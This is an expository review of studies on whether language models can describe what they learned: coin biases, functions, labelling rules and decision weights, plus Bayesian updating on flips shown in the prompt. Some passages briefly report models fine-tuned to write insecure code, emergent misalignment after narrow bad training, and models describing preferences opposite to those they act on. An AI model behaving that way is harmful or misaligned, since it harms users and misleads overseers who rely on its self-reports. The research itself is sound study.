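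The free-form test was not much better at distinguishing the true bias from the learned one, because it accepts any answer within 0.1 of the target. For a 70% coin, it accepts 0.6 to 0.8 if the target is the true bias and 0.72 to 0.92 if the target is the learned one, so an answer of 0.75 is correct either way. The ranges overlap less for the 80% coin, where only answers between 0.87 and 0.9 fall in both. This makes GPT-4's improvement mildly interesting, but it comes from eight models, and GPT-3.5 got worse.

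### The same flips in a prompt

*Connecting the Dots* also tested whether GPT-3.5 could answer the questions without fine-tuning, using up to 200 relevant training documents placed in the prompt before each question. The test again allowed no written reasoning. On the coin questions, the model did essentially no better than the baselines, and going from 10 documents to 200 made little or no difference. Two hundred flips are enough for an ideal observer to choose between a bias of 0.7 and one of 0.8 with an error rate of about 5%, so the model failed to use the evidence in the prompt.

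The paper concludes that the models probably learned the bias during fine-tuning and didn't work it out when asked. To work it out then, a model would have had to memorise individual flips, recall many of them from its weights and count them in a single step. That seems unlikely, because the same kind of model couldn't count 200 flips given in its prompt.

That doesn't follow if a fine-tuned model can work out the bias by consulting its own tendency to print heads, because it then has no need to recall past flips. The prompt experiment gives no evidence about whether it can. The failure may also be specific to GPT-3.5 and these prompts. The researchers didn't try to improve performance in this condition, and they mention that GPT-4 did better in preliminary trials. Gupta, Corona and colleagues found in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* that other models broadly follow the rules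 of probability when they update on flips in a prompt.

### A later test with 100 coins

Some newer coin studies, such as *BayesBench* (2026), put the flips in the prompt, so they don't test what a model learns from training. *Self-CTRL* (Pres, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to repeating the original experiment. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small chat model from 2024, on 100 named coins with biases between 0.1 and 0.9. Each document of flips contained 100 flips of one coin. For 50 of the coins, the training data also included a short Python function that gave the bias. For the other 50, the data contained only flips, and the researchers later asked the model to write the function.

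They scored the stated biases with

R² = 1 − Σ(s − p)²/Σ(p − p̄)²,

where p̄ is the average bias of the coins. A perfect set of answers scores 1. Giving the average bias for every coin scores 0, and anything worse is negative. On 40 of the coins that the model knew only from flips, R² was −0.40. If the biases of these coins were spread evenly from 0.1 to 0.9, the typical error was about 0.27, while answering "0.5" every time would have given an error of 0.23. When the researchers replaced p with the share of heads in the model's own flips, R² was −0.23.

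Pres and colleagues describe the model's flips as calibrated. If they are, the model samples well but describes its coins badly, and overshoot can't explain the mismatch.

Answers with a negative R² can still contain information about the bias. If the stated biases had the same average and spread as the true ones, an R² of −0.40 would correspond to a correlation of 0.30 between them. This would fit the older result quite well, since the answers would depend on the bias but be too inaccurate to use.

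The experiments are hard to compare because they differ in ways that could have made the question easier or harder for this model. A single document of 100 flips nearly determines the bias, so the model had less need to combine evidence across documents. It had also practised writing the function for 50 other coins, which should have helped. But that practice may have taught it to memorise a number for each name. The model was also small, and *Connecting the Dots* found this kind of reasoning especially unreliable in smaller models.

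Pres and colleagues then trained the model to make its statements match its flips. For each of the 40 coins, they sampled a run with h heads and t tails, sampled ten candidate functions, and rewarded each stated bias s by

[h log s + t log(1 − s)]/(h + t).

The reward is highest when s equals the share of heads in the run, and it does not depend on the true bias. A penalty kept the flips from changing much. After training, R² was 0.60 against the true biases and 0.65 against the model's own flips, and the typical error had fallen to about 0.15.

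The remaining ten coins are more informative because the researchers left them out of this second stage. For these coins, the R² between the model's statements and its flips still rose from 0.24 to 0.64. Nobody had told the model their biases or rewarded any statement about them, so the information must have come from the original training on flips. Most likely, the network already contained this information and learned to put it into words in the second stage. Zhang, Li and Griffiths had to make this connection from outside the network, with a probe.

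However, ten coins is a small sample, and the choice of coins alone can evidently change the score a lot. Before the second stage, the model had received the same kind of training on these ten coins as on the other 40, yet R² against its flips was 0.24 for one group and −0.23 for the other.

The experiment also does not show whether the statements describe the coins or the model. Both before and after the second stage, the statements were slightly closer to the model's flips than to the true biases, but the two are nearly the same when the flips are calibrated.

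### An experiment that would separate coin from model

A better design would use a model with public weights, so that the experimenter controls the training loss and can read q directly. It could use 19 coins, with p from 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05, and 1,500 single-flip documents for each coin. An ideal observer could then distinguish even the hardest neighbouring pair, 0.50 and 0.55, with an error rate under 3%. The share of heads should equal p exactly in every format, the names should change from run to run, and no document should state any coin's bias.

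Before asking the model about any coin, the experimenter would check q at temperature 1 in every training format and in a few formats the model hasn't seen. If q is more than, say, 0.02 away from p, the model isn't ready for the test. Comparing the base and chat versions of the same model would also help explain the overshoot. If only the chat version overshoots, its earlier post-training is the likely cause. If neither does, OpenAI's fine-tuning service is the most likely cause.

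With q equal to p, a correct answer would show that a calibrated sampler can state its rate, but it would still be true of both the coin and the model. A second set of runs should therefore use exactly the same flips and produce a different q. One way is to divide the logits by 2 before computing the training loss. The loss is then lowest when the halved logits give p, so at temperature 1 the model's odds are the square of the coin's:

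q = p²/(p² + (1 − p)²).

A coin with an 80% chance of heads gets a q of 0.94, and one with a 60% chance gets 0.69, although the documents still show 80% and 60% heads. The value the model states should then depend on whether it is describing q or the share of heads in the documents.

| What the answer follows | p = 0.6, q = 0.60 | p = 0.6, q = 0.69 | p = 0.8, q = 0.80 | p = 0.8, q = 0.94 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
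| The coin's rate | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| The model's own rate | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| Only the favoured side | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The 0.75 in the last row stands for whatever number the model usually gives for a coin that favours heads. Real answers would probably fall between the rows, so the experimenter should average many sampled answers for each coin and measure how much the average changes when p changes and when only q changes. Counting answers within 0.1 of a target would lose most of this information.

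The same runs should include several sizes of one model family. In the interview, Evans suggested finding a version of such a task on which a model with one billion parameters beats chance, then moving up to the largest models available. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 provide only two data points, and they may differ in architecture and fine-tuning method as well as in size.

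## Models fine-tuned on functions, choices and rules

Arithmetic functions avoid two problems with coins. A single flip carries little information, and the models in *Connecting the Dots* exaggerated the bias. If a model already assumes that an unknown function adds a constant, one example, such as an input of 19 and an output of 24, shows that the constant is 5. Each input also has only one correct output, so a model that exaggerates its probabilities gets closer to the right answer.

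A function that adds a constant should also be easier to describe than a coin, because its outputs are numbers. For f(x) = x + 5, the constant 5 is the output f(0). A model that can compute the function and recognise it as addition could get the constant from its own answer for f(0).

### Nineteen functions

The Functions task in *Connecting the Dots* used 19 functions on whole numbers, including x + 14, 3x, the remainder after dividing by 2, and a test of whether x is at least 3. Each function had a random six-letter name. Each training document was a few lines of Python that printed a function's output for an input between −99 and 98. The researchers fine-tuned ten copies of GPT-3.5 on 96,000 documents each, of which about 5,000 were relevant to any one question. Eight of the functions also appeared in documents that combined them, for example by adding two outputs, while the other 11 appeared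 only in input-output examples.

The researchers then asked for a one-line Python definition and ran the model's code to see whether it computed the right function. The models could define most of the simple functions, though not reliably, and had trouble with combinations such as 3x + 2. They defined x − 1 correctly about 65% of the time but showed no sign of success with x + 5. Both functions were among the 11 with only plain examples, so extra practice with one of them can't explain the difference.

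When asked about x + 5, the models often answered x + 1, x + 2 or x + 3. They got the kind of function and the sign of the constant right but its size wrong, much as the coin models did better on the direction of a bias than on its value. The paper doesn't establish why this happened with x + 5 and not with x − 1, but it suggests several possible causes, including quirks of the training data, the way the model splits text into tokens, and noise. Some of the random names also misled the models. When a name began with "py", the models sometimes wrote the text that Python displays when someone prints a function object, including a memory address.

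In a second set of runs, the 20 functions added or subtracted constants as large as 883, and the models defined even x + 883 well. They were therefore probably not just recognising functions whose definitions they had often seen before fine-tuning. The failure on x + 5 also looks more like an accident of that function than a limit on how precisely a model can state what it has learned.

Given an output, the models could also find an input that produced it, although training had only shown the input first. They were worse at combining functions. On the functions with only plain examples, they beat the baseline by 6% when applying one function to the output of another and by 20% when adding or subtracting two outputs.

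### Two functions without a name

In the coin and function tasks, the training documents name the thing the model has to learn about. The model can associate what it learns with that name, and the name is also a clue that there is something to learn. The Mixture of Functions task in *Connecting the Dots* removes the name. The researchers trained each model on two functions from a list of five: x + 5, x − 1, 3x, x mod 2, and x/2 rounded down. For each document, they picked one of the two at random and showed three inputs with their outputs. They never named a function or mentioned that there were two.

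A model can work out which function a document uses from the first input-output pair, but it has to predict the first output without that information. If the two functions are x − 1 and 3x and the first input is 10, the model should assign probability 0.5 to each of 9 and 30. The models learned the training distribution almost perfectly. The sharpening that distorted predictions for the biased coins has no effect here, because dividing two equal logits by any temperature leaves them equal.

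After training each model, the researchers showed it all five functions and asked which ones could have been used. An answer counted only if it named exactly the two correct functions. GPT-3.5 did poorly, although it beat a baseline that measured how often models chose a given pair regardless of their training. GPT-4 did better on the task's questions overall but was no better at predicting outputs.

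This is the clearest published case of models sampling well but describing the process poorly. The models that failed the question had produced the right outputs at the right rates, so a learning error can't explain the failure. The data were also sufficient to identify the two functions, since every document shows three results from the same function. The models only had to answer with letters, so they didn't have to find a numeral or write a definition.

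The scoring was strict, however, because a model had to get the whole list of five functions right. A model that judged each function correctly 80% of the time, independently of the others, would get the whole list right only 33% of the time (0.8⁵). That would look like poor self-description even though the model had learned a good deal. The models could also say how many functions there were, and give the larger or smaller of the two possible outputs for an input. This last task is less demanding, because a model could compute both outputs and compare them without identifying either function.

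The missing name may have contributed to the poor result, but the comparison with the named functions doesn't isolate its effect, because the mixture task also required the model to find exactly two functions instead of describing one. The mixture was always 50/50, and none of the questions asked for the proportions, so the task can't show whether a model could correctly state the rate at which it samples.

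### Rules that GPT-3 followed but couldn't state

In *Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?*, Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans (2024) found a larger gap between behaviour and description in an older model. Their dataset, ArticulateRules, contains strings of five words or digits labelled True or False according to a simple rule, such as "contains the word 'lizard'". They fine-tuned OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 to label new strings after seeing 32 labelled ones in the prompt. They then kept the ten types of rule on which it labelled every ordinary test string correctly.

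A model can label ordinary strings correctly without following the intended rule. For instance, it might accept "lizard" in capitals when the rule is case-sensitive. The researchers therefore trained the model further on strings altered with, for example, misspellings, synonyms and extra spaces. It then labelled more than 90% of both ordinary and altered strings correctly for all ten types of rule.

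When asked to state the rule in words, the model scored 0% on 200 test cases. An explanation could differ from the intended wording and still count as correct if it described the model's behaviour on a wide range of strings. Fine-tuning on correct explanations of the other rules barely helped. The model still scored 0% on seven of the ten rule types and exceeded 15% on only one. It did somewhat better when choosing between two explanations. It beat chance on about half of the types before any training on explanations and on nine of them afterwards.

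These failures are more serious because the question included labelled examples. Sixteen examples were enough for a person to work out every rule in the dataset. GPT-3 could have succeeded either by describing what it had learned to do or by inferring the rule from the examples.

One possible explanation is that fine-tuning added little more than a linear classifier. Suppose the network already computes an internal vector h that records many features of the text. To label a string, it only needs to compute

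w · h + b,

and print True if the result is positive. As with a coin whose bias is just a fixed shift in the logits, nothing in training the weights w and the constant b connects them with a sentence about lizards.

In this experiment, though, a classifier that looked only at the new string would often fail, because the word in the rule changes from prompt to prompt. The classifier would need an h that already compares the new string with the labelled ones. This is possible, since transformers are good at finding such matches, but the untrained part of the network would then do most of the computation.

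The failure may also be specific to GPT-3, which was bad at explaining rules even without fine-tuning. When Sherburn and colleagues gave untuned models labelled examples and tested each on the three types of rule it classified best, GPT-3 stated 7% of the rules correctly and GPT-4 stated 72%. A model that can't explain a rule from examples in its prompt is unlikely to explain one it learned through fine-tuning.

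The rules may not have described GPT-3's behaviour exactly, either. For many of them, the plain English version was a good approximation that failed on unfamiliar input. When the researchers left one kind of alteration out of training and then tested on it, accuracy stayed above 90% for all ten types of rule on strings with inserted instructions, but for only six on strings with extra spaces and three on strings with Markdown formatting.

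### Describing a taste for risk

Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can describe their own learned behaviour, rather than something outside the model such as a coin, a function or a labelling rule. In one experiment, they trained models on examples of choices between options such as a 50% chance of a large reward and a smaller guaranteed one, always in favour of the gamble. When asked how they approach such decisions, the models described themselves as risk-seeking, although the training data never described them that way.

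Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, repeated the experiment with Gemma-2-9B, a small model from Google. For example, they asked the model whether it preferred risk or safety, or asked it to rate its appetite for risk from 0 to 100. All of its answers reflected the trained behaviour. For a model trained to write insecure code, 85% of answers did. Two other models had learned to get the other person in a conversation to say a hidden word. Their answers reflected the word in 66% of cases when it was "ring" and 56% when it was "spring".

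The scores are lower for the hidden words, where a correct answer has to be more specific, but the experiments also used different models and questions. The perfect score for risk shows only that the model reported the right direction. A model that rated itself 100 whether it took 70% or 99% of the gambles would get the same score. Testing whether reports track the degree of the trait would require training models to gamble at several rates and comparing their ratings.

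Research on a different trait, harmfulness, gives some evidence about whether models can report the degree of a trait. Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad answers can make it harmful in unrelated conversations, an effect called emergent misalignment. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) compared what such models said about themselves with independent measurements of how harmful they were. The models described themselves as more harmful after the bad training, and their descriptions shifted back after further training had made them safer. Models trained on trivia also showed stronger effects than models trained on code. This is better evidence than a single rating, but a few stages of training are too few to show whether models can report an exact value.

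### The weights behind a choice

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, tested whether models can report numbers. They invented 100 decision-makers, each with one kind of choice to make. Macbeth, for example, was always shopping for a condo. The options in each case differed on five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height. For each decision-maker, the researchers drew five weights at random between −100 and 100, and the preferred option was the one with the higher value of

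ω₁a₁ + ω₂a₂ + ω₃a₃ + ω₄a₄ + ω₅a₅,

where the ω's are the weights and the a's are the option's attributes, rescaled to a common range. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices for each decision-maker. The weights themselves never appeared in the training data.

The random weights play the role of the coin's true probability p. To find the equivalent of q, the weights that the model had actually learned, the researchers had it make 50 new choices for each decision-maker and fitted a logistic regression. This method looks for weights β that best predict the choices, usually with a formula of the form

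P(choose A) = 1/(1 + e^(−D)), with D = Σ βᵢ(aᵢ − bᵢ),

where aᵢ and bᵢ are the attributes of the two options. If the model tends to pick the condo with the lower ceiling when everything else is similar, the fitted weight for ceiling height comes out negative.

For the equivalent of s, they showed the model two options and asked it to report how heavily it was weighing each attribute, without making the choice. They averaged its answers over ten such prompts. All the questions came in separate conversations, so the model couldn't see its earlier choices.

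The results below are correlations, for which 1 is a perfect linear match and 0 is no linear relationship.

| Comparison | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights and learned weights | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Learned weights and the model's reports | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Learned weights and reports by the model before fine-tuning | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Learned weights and reports after training on correct reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |

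General knowledge does not seem to explain the accuracy of the models' reports on the random weights. A model could guess that ceiling height has a positive weight because most people like high ceilings, but Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones. Such guesses could succeed only if fine-tuning left some of the model's ordinary preferences in place. To test for this, the third row of the table gives results for the original models, which had the same general knowledge. Their reports were almost unrelated to the weights that the fine-tuned models used.

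The correlations are weaker evidence that the models can report the *size* of a weight. If the learned weights are spread evenly between −100 and 100, a model that answered 50 for every positive weight and −50 for every negative one would have a correlation of 0.87. If it got the sign right 81% of the time, the correlation would be 0.54, the same as GPT-4o's. It could match even the correlations of about 0.75 after further training by getting 93% of the signs right. The models may well have reported more than the signs, but to show this, one would have to compare reported and learned sizes separately among weights with the same sign.

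The models may also have used a shortcut. Each prompt for a report showed two options, so a model could first work out which one it would choose, then give a positive weight to every attribute on which that option scored higher and a negative weight to the rest. A single report would be crude, but the average of ten would have a correlation of about 0.7 with the true weights, by a rough calculation that assumes random options. A model that can predict its own choice could therefore match the reported scores without access to the weights. Researchers could test this with the existing data by checking whether each report favors the option that the model would pick.

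For the last row of the table, Plunkett and colleagues fine-tuned the models again, on correct reports for half of the decision-makers, and tested them on the other half. They used the random weights as the target answers, rather than the weights the models had learned, so that the models couldn't improve merely by learning to report where common sense had pulled their choices away from the random weights.

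This training also improved reports about 100 new decision-makers for whom the models had learned no special preferences. The correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. The general-knowledge objection is stronger here because these weights weren't random, so the same common sense could shape both the choices and the reports. Common sense alone doesn't explain the gain, since the training used random weights, but the models may have learned to use the scale better.

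Without such training, a model's account of an ordinary decision is often wrong. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) compared the attribute that models named with the one that seemed to drive their choices, according to a statistical model of those choices. The two attributes matched 61% of the time. Some mismatches occurred when several attributes had similar influence, but others occurred when one clearly mattered most.

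### Reports that appear late in training

*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) describes the same kind of experiment on open models and shows how choices and reports develop during training. The researchers fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen3 models, which ranged from 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters, on the choices of 100 characters. Models of every size learned to choose well, with a correlation of about 0.9 between the intended and learned weights. Only the 32-billion-parameter model began to report its new weights accurately.

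Its reports improved much later than its choices in a longer run:

| Checkpoint | Intended and learned weights | Learned and reported weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| 3,000 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

Nothing in the training data rewarded accurate reports. If the researchers had stopped at the first checkpoint, they would have found a model that chose well but described its preferences badly, and they might have concluded that it couldn't describe them. The negative results for coins, mixtures and rules were each measured after a particular amount of training, so some might have changed with more training. An experiment on coins should therefore ask the model about the bias at several points during training, including after q has stopped changing.

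The early checkpoint is also evidence against the idea that the model infers its weights by predicting a choice. The model already chose fairly well at that point, so it had good choices to infer the weights from, but its reports were poor. It may still have learned this shortcut later.

More training doesn't always make the reports more accurate. The reports of the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models ended up negatively correlated with their choices, so the models tended to claim the opposite of the preferences they acted on. A model with no information about its weights should score near zero. Reports don't always lag behind choices, either. In Google's Gemma-4 family, Atkinson and colleagues found accurate reports only in the 31-billion-parameter model, and those reports didn't show the same lag.

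The effect of size is consistent with the difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on coins, but the models compared here come from one family and had the same kind of fine-tuning. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that accurate reports depend on where training stores the preferences in the network. Testing this idea requires evidence from the network's internals.

### Stored descriptions and current behaviour

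An accurate report doesn't have to come from the process it describes. Training on Macbeth's choices might give a model a tendency to pick low ceilings and, as a side effect, a separate tendency to write a negative number when asked about Macbeth and ceilings. The reports would then match the choices without depending on them. Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, credit the experiment with strong controls against guessing from the prompt, but point out that it may show stored self-knowledge rather than monitoring of a decision as it happens.

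*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) interprets the risk experiments more generously, as requiring privileged access, which is knowledge a model has of itself that an outsider with the same evidence would lack. The two views are partly compatible, because even a stored description is information in the model's weights that an outsider can't read from the prompt. But Singh and colleagues argue that this isn't enough for introspection in a strong sense, because a network uses its internal states for every task, including ones nobody would call introspection, such as judging whether a film review is positive.

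For the coin, a model that answers "80%" because training stored that number in its weights would still count as articulating the bias, since no document stated it. But a stored description could become out of date if the model's behaviour later changed. The realigned models described above updated their descriptions along with their behaviour, but the extra training could have changed each one separately.

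*Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) steered models by adding vectors to their internal activations. Vectors that represented descriptions of a risk-taker or a personality type changed what the models said about themselves, but had no clear effect on the risks they took in any of 40 combinations of method, model and task. Vectors based on the models' own choices changed their risk-taking in all 16 combinations tested.

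Training a model on its own record may not connect the two either. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, found that this kind of fine-tuning can teach a model to make narrow predictions about its behaviour, but that it also changes the behaviour and the improvement doesn't transfer broadly. The transfer Plunkett and colleagues observed was between decisions of the same form, with five weighted attributes, so it's unclear whether their training would help a model report the bias of a coin.

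## Coin flips shown in the prompt

A model fine-tuned on flips has to answer questions about the coin from its weights, but a model shown the flips in its prompt can count them. Suppose a prompt lists 64 flips, 48 of them heads, and asks for p, the coin's chance of heads. The model might base the answer "75%" on q, its own tendency to continue the list with heads, or equally on the share of heads in the list, which anyone can work out without knowing anything about the model. A correct statement of p is therefore no evidence that the model can report q.

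A correct answer may come from counting the flips in the prompt, even if the model writes no reasoning, because a network can add up evidence internally as it processes the prompt. A wrong answer is ambiguous too, since the model may be bad at counting. For example, GPT-3.5 gained almost nothing from 200 visible flips in *Connecting the Dots*, but this is weak evidence about whether it can access its own flip rate.

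### Models that start out expecting heads

Gupta and colleagues measured how coin flips shown in the prompt change q. They used open models with roughly 2 to 8 billion parameters, including Gemma-2, Phi-2, Llama-3.1, Mistral and OLMoE. They tested most of these both before and after instruction tuning (the fine-tuning that turns a base model into a chat model). To study the effect of size, they added the Pythia family, which ranges from 70 million to 12 billion parameters.

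They didn't sample any flips. They gave each model an unfinished sentence about a coin that had just landed and read off the probability of each ending. Some models split "tails" into two tokens, in which case the researchers multiplied the probabilities of the two. They then rescaled the results so that the two outcomes summed to 1:

q = P(heads) / (P(heads) + P(tails)).

The choice of rescaling matters because a model can put most of its probability on other words. If "heads" has probability 0.03 and "tails" 0.01, this formula gives 0.75. Some earlier work applied the softmax function to the probabilities, which would give 0.505 here and make almost any model look fair.

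With no flips in the prompt, every model favoured heads. Gupta and colleagues then added a sentence stating the percentage of flips that land heads. The base models kept giving heads about 60% to 80%, almost regardless of the stated percentage. The instruction-tuned models did somewhat better, mainly when the stated percentage was 0% or 100%. Larger Pythia models were no better than smaller ones.

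Flips shown in the prompt had more effect than an explicit instruction about the bias. As few as three brought the models noticeably closer to the target, although even 100 didn't bring them all the way. The paper concludes that the flips outweigh the instruction, but the researchers measured the two effects separately and didn't test which one a model follows when they conflict.

### One update, calculated and measured

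A Bayesian can represent a belief about a coin's bias with a Beta distribution, Beta(*a*, *b*), as if they had already seen *a* heads and *b* tails. Its mean is *a*/(*a* + *b*), and after *h* more heads and *t* more tails it becomes Beta(*a* + *h*, *b* + *t*). Someone who starts at Beta(7, 3) expects heads 70% of the time. If 20 of the next 100 flips are heads, the belief becomes Beta(27, 83), with a mean of 0.245. Although the updating is perfect, the skewed start leaves the estimate 0.045 above the actual share of 0.2. Gupta and colleagues attribute most of their models' errors to bad starting beliefs, followed by roughly correct updates.

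*Same Answer, Different Future* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) showed chat models records of up to 64 flips and reports a measured value that we can compare with the following calculation. Starting from a Beta(1, 1) prior, which gives Laplace's rule, the predicted chance of heads is 49/66, or 0.742, after 48 heads in 64 flips, and 17/66, or 0.258, after 16 heads in 64. The two predictions differ by 0.48.

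Li and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B's probability of heads on the next flip rose with the share of heads in the record, with a slope of 0.74. The same change in the record, from 25% heads to 75%, would raise that probability by 0.37. A Bayesian would respond this weakly if the starting belief carried as much weight as about 22 flips instead of 2. The model uses the evidence but gives it too little weight.

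The order of the flips also matters. Gupta and colleagues showed their models 100 flips, the first 50 from a coin with a 75% chance of heads and the last 50 from one with a 25% chance. Ordinary Bayesian updating did not fit the models' predictions. A version that gradually forgets did much better. At each flip, it multiplies both counts by a discount γ and then adds 1 to the count for the side that came up:

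- after heads, a becomes γa + 1 and b becomes γb
- after tails, a becomes γa and b becomes γb + 1

With γ = 1, this is the ordinary update. With a smaller γ, the total a + b settles at 1/(1 − γ), which is effectively the number of past flips the model uses. Once it has settled, a single tail multiplies the predicted chance of heads by γ. The first column below is from the paper, and the other two follow from it.

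| Model | Fitted γ | Flips remembered | Chance of heads after one tail, if it was 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.91 | 11.2 | 0.73 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.88 | 8.4 | 0.70 |
| Phi-2 | 0.88 | 8.2 | 0.70 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.69 | 3.2 | 0.55 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.49 | 2.0 | 0.39 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.47 | 1.9 | 0.37 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0.33 | 1.5 | 0.26 |
| Gemma-2-2B-Instruct | 0.31 | 1.4 | 0.25 |

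These losses are severe, although the paper calls the discount slight. An ordinary Bayesian who had seen 80 heads in 100 flips would lower their estimate of the chance of heads by less than 0.01 after one more tail. Even with the best memory in the table, the estimate for a steady 80% coin would fluctuate with a standard deviation of about 0.09, nearly the whole distance between 0.7 and 0.8. A model that discounts earlier flips this way also violates exchangeability. "Near-Bayesian" fairly describes the direction in which the predictions move, but not how much evidence the models use.

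The fitted values may exaggerate the problem, since forgetting old flips is sensible when a coin's bias changes halfway through. Li and colleagues measured memory differently, by adding 16 new flips to a record of 64 and comparing the influence of the old flips with that of the new ones. Across nine models, the 64 old flips had as much influence as 20 to 53 new ones.

*BayesBench* tested seven models of 3 to 70 billion parameters on coins whose bias stayed fixed for 100 flips. The models' predictions for different coins moved apart as they saw more flips, more clearly in the larger models. But the smaller models' predictions often stayed too close to one half, and the larger models' predictions often went too far toward 0 or 1. The smaller models also gave visibly different predictions when the same flips arrived one per message instead of all in a single prompt.

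### Two questions about the same flips

Gupta and colleagues never asked a model what the coin's bias was. *BayesBench* treats the probability a model assigns to heads on the next flip as its estimate of the bias. These two numbers are equal for an ideal Bayesian, because both are the mean of the same Beta distribution, but they may differ for a language model.

Of the studies discussed here that put evidence in the prompt, only the one by Li and colleagues measured both q and s on the same flips. They took q to be the probability the model gave to heads as the next item in the record. For s, they asked the model for the expected number of heads in the next 100 tosses and divided the answer by 100. They used six models of 8 to 32 billion parameters for this comparison.

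Stated probabilities tend to cluster on a few values, which can hide a relationship with q. In *TRIAGE* (2026), where models estimated medical risks without written reasoning, seven values made up 75% of the estimates from one model and 87% of those from another. Li and colleagues reduced this problem by averaging the whole numbers from 0 to 100, weighting each by the probability the model gave it.

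In the smaller models, the flips affected how the model continued the record (q) much more than what it said about the coin (s). The slope of q against the share of heads was 0.74 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.45 for Qwen3-8B. For s, the slopes in the three smallest models were 0.02, 0.20 and 0.32.

The wording of the question caused part of the gap. Asking for the chance of heads on the next toss raised the slopes for s to between 0.43 and 0.66. Replacing the list of flips with the number of heads and tails raised them further, to between 0.93 and 1.02. So the models could work out a probability from the counts, and their main difficulty was counting the heads and tails in the list.

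Stating a probability in words in the prompt had the opposite effect. Llama-3.1-8B's q barely changed with the probability given (a slope of 0.01), although the smaller models' stated estimates followed it well. Li and colleagues suggest this is one reason Gupta and colleagues found flips more effective than instructions, since instructions barely affected the number Gupta and colleagues were measuring.

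Written counting almost closed the gap and also gives the best evidence for the counting confound. After Qwen3-8B counted the heads in writing, the slope for s was 0.96, about twice the slope of 0.45 for its q. An accurate report of q wouldn't follow the flips more closely than q itself does. Li and colleagues also found that when models wrote down a count, their answers followed it even if it was wrong, so these answers describe what the model has just written rather than how it would flip.

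The larger models' results are harder to interpret. When the models answered without writing anything first, Qwen3-32B's stated estimates followed the record with a slope of 0.59 and Qwen3.8-27B's with a slope of 0.97. Both models seldom got the number of heads right when asked to count, so they weren't just counting exactly and dividing. They may have roughly estimated the share of heads, or used whatever also determines their next flip. A good slope for s is compatible with both explanations.

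### Producing random flips and recognising a pattern

*In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences* (Bigelow, Lubana and colleagues, 2023) tested OpenAI models of the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generation on two tasks. In one, the models generated flips of a coin whose bias the prompt stated. In the other, they described the source of a sequence by judging whether it was a random process or a non-random algorithm.

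For the first task, the researchers collected 200 sequences of up to 50 flips from each model at each of 13 biases. The average share of tails followed the stated probability closely for GPT-4 and roughly for text-davinci-003, an early GPT-3.5 model. But the share varied less between sequences than chance would produce, which for 50 flips of a fair coin is a standard deviation of about 0.07. The sequences also contained too few long runs of the same side.

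People make the same mistake when they try to imitate a coin, and Bigelow and colleagues borrowed a simple model of it from psychology. If the target probability of tails is p and the share of tails in the last five flips is m, the next flip is tails with probability

2p − m,

cut off at 0 and 1. For a fair coin, four tails in the last five flips give a probability of 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, and five tails in a row give 0. Sequences produced this way have the right average because each flip corrects for the ones before it. The formula matched the GPT-3.5 sequences better than a real coin did, although the model also repeated some longer stretches more often than the formula predicts.

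So a model can produce the right share of tails even if q doesn't equal p at any single flip. When the prompt stated a probability of exactly 50%, the models mostly alternated heads and tails, but they didn't do this at 49% or 51%. Both versions of ChatGPT the researchers analysed handled tails probabilities below one half but behaved erratically at higher ones, where most of their sequences ended up repeating "Tails".

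The judgment task used repeating patterns, such as heads, tails, tails. GPT-3.5 classified short sequences as random with high confidence. As the pattern continued, it switched abruptly to classifying the sequence as non-random, also with high confidence. When asked to continue a sequence, another GPT-3.5 version switched in a similar way from generating random-looking flips to repeating the pattern.

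Bigelow and colleagues interpret the jumps as the model switching between hypotheses, using one at a time instead of averaging over several. The steepness of the jumps alone doesn't distinguish the two, because an ideal observer who averages would also change its estimate quickly. Each flip that fits a fixed pattern doubles the odds of the pattern against a fair coin, so this observer would go from 10% to 90% confidence in about six flips.

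The two tasks show that these models could imitate a biased coin and detect a pattern, but neither task connects q with s. In the first, the prompt stated the bias, so the model had nothing to infer. In the second, the model judged the visible sequence but gave no rate, and it could make that judgment without any knowledge of its own flips.

### Describing a hidden map and using it

Models can also be tested on random walks, which are a richer hidden process than a coin. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) assigned unrelated words to the squares of a 4-by-4 or 5-by-5 grid, then listed the words along a random walk between neighbouring squares. In similar tasks, they arranged words on a line and listed random pairs of neighbours. The prompt never mentioned the layout, but a long enough list reveals which words are next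 to each other.

The test covered four frontier reasoning models from 2025, which write out long chains of reasoning before answering. GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro were good at naming a possible next word, especially on the grids, while Gemini 2.5 Flash was worse. The test accepted any neighbour of the current word, so a model that always chose the same neighbour would get full marks. It therefore doesn't measure whether q matches the probabilities of the walk.

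The researchers asked only the two Gemini models to describe the structure behind a walk. Both did well but not perfectly. Gemini 2.5 Pro graded the answers leniently, accepting any that mentioned a grid of the right size, even one that put every word on the wrong square.

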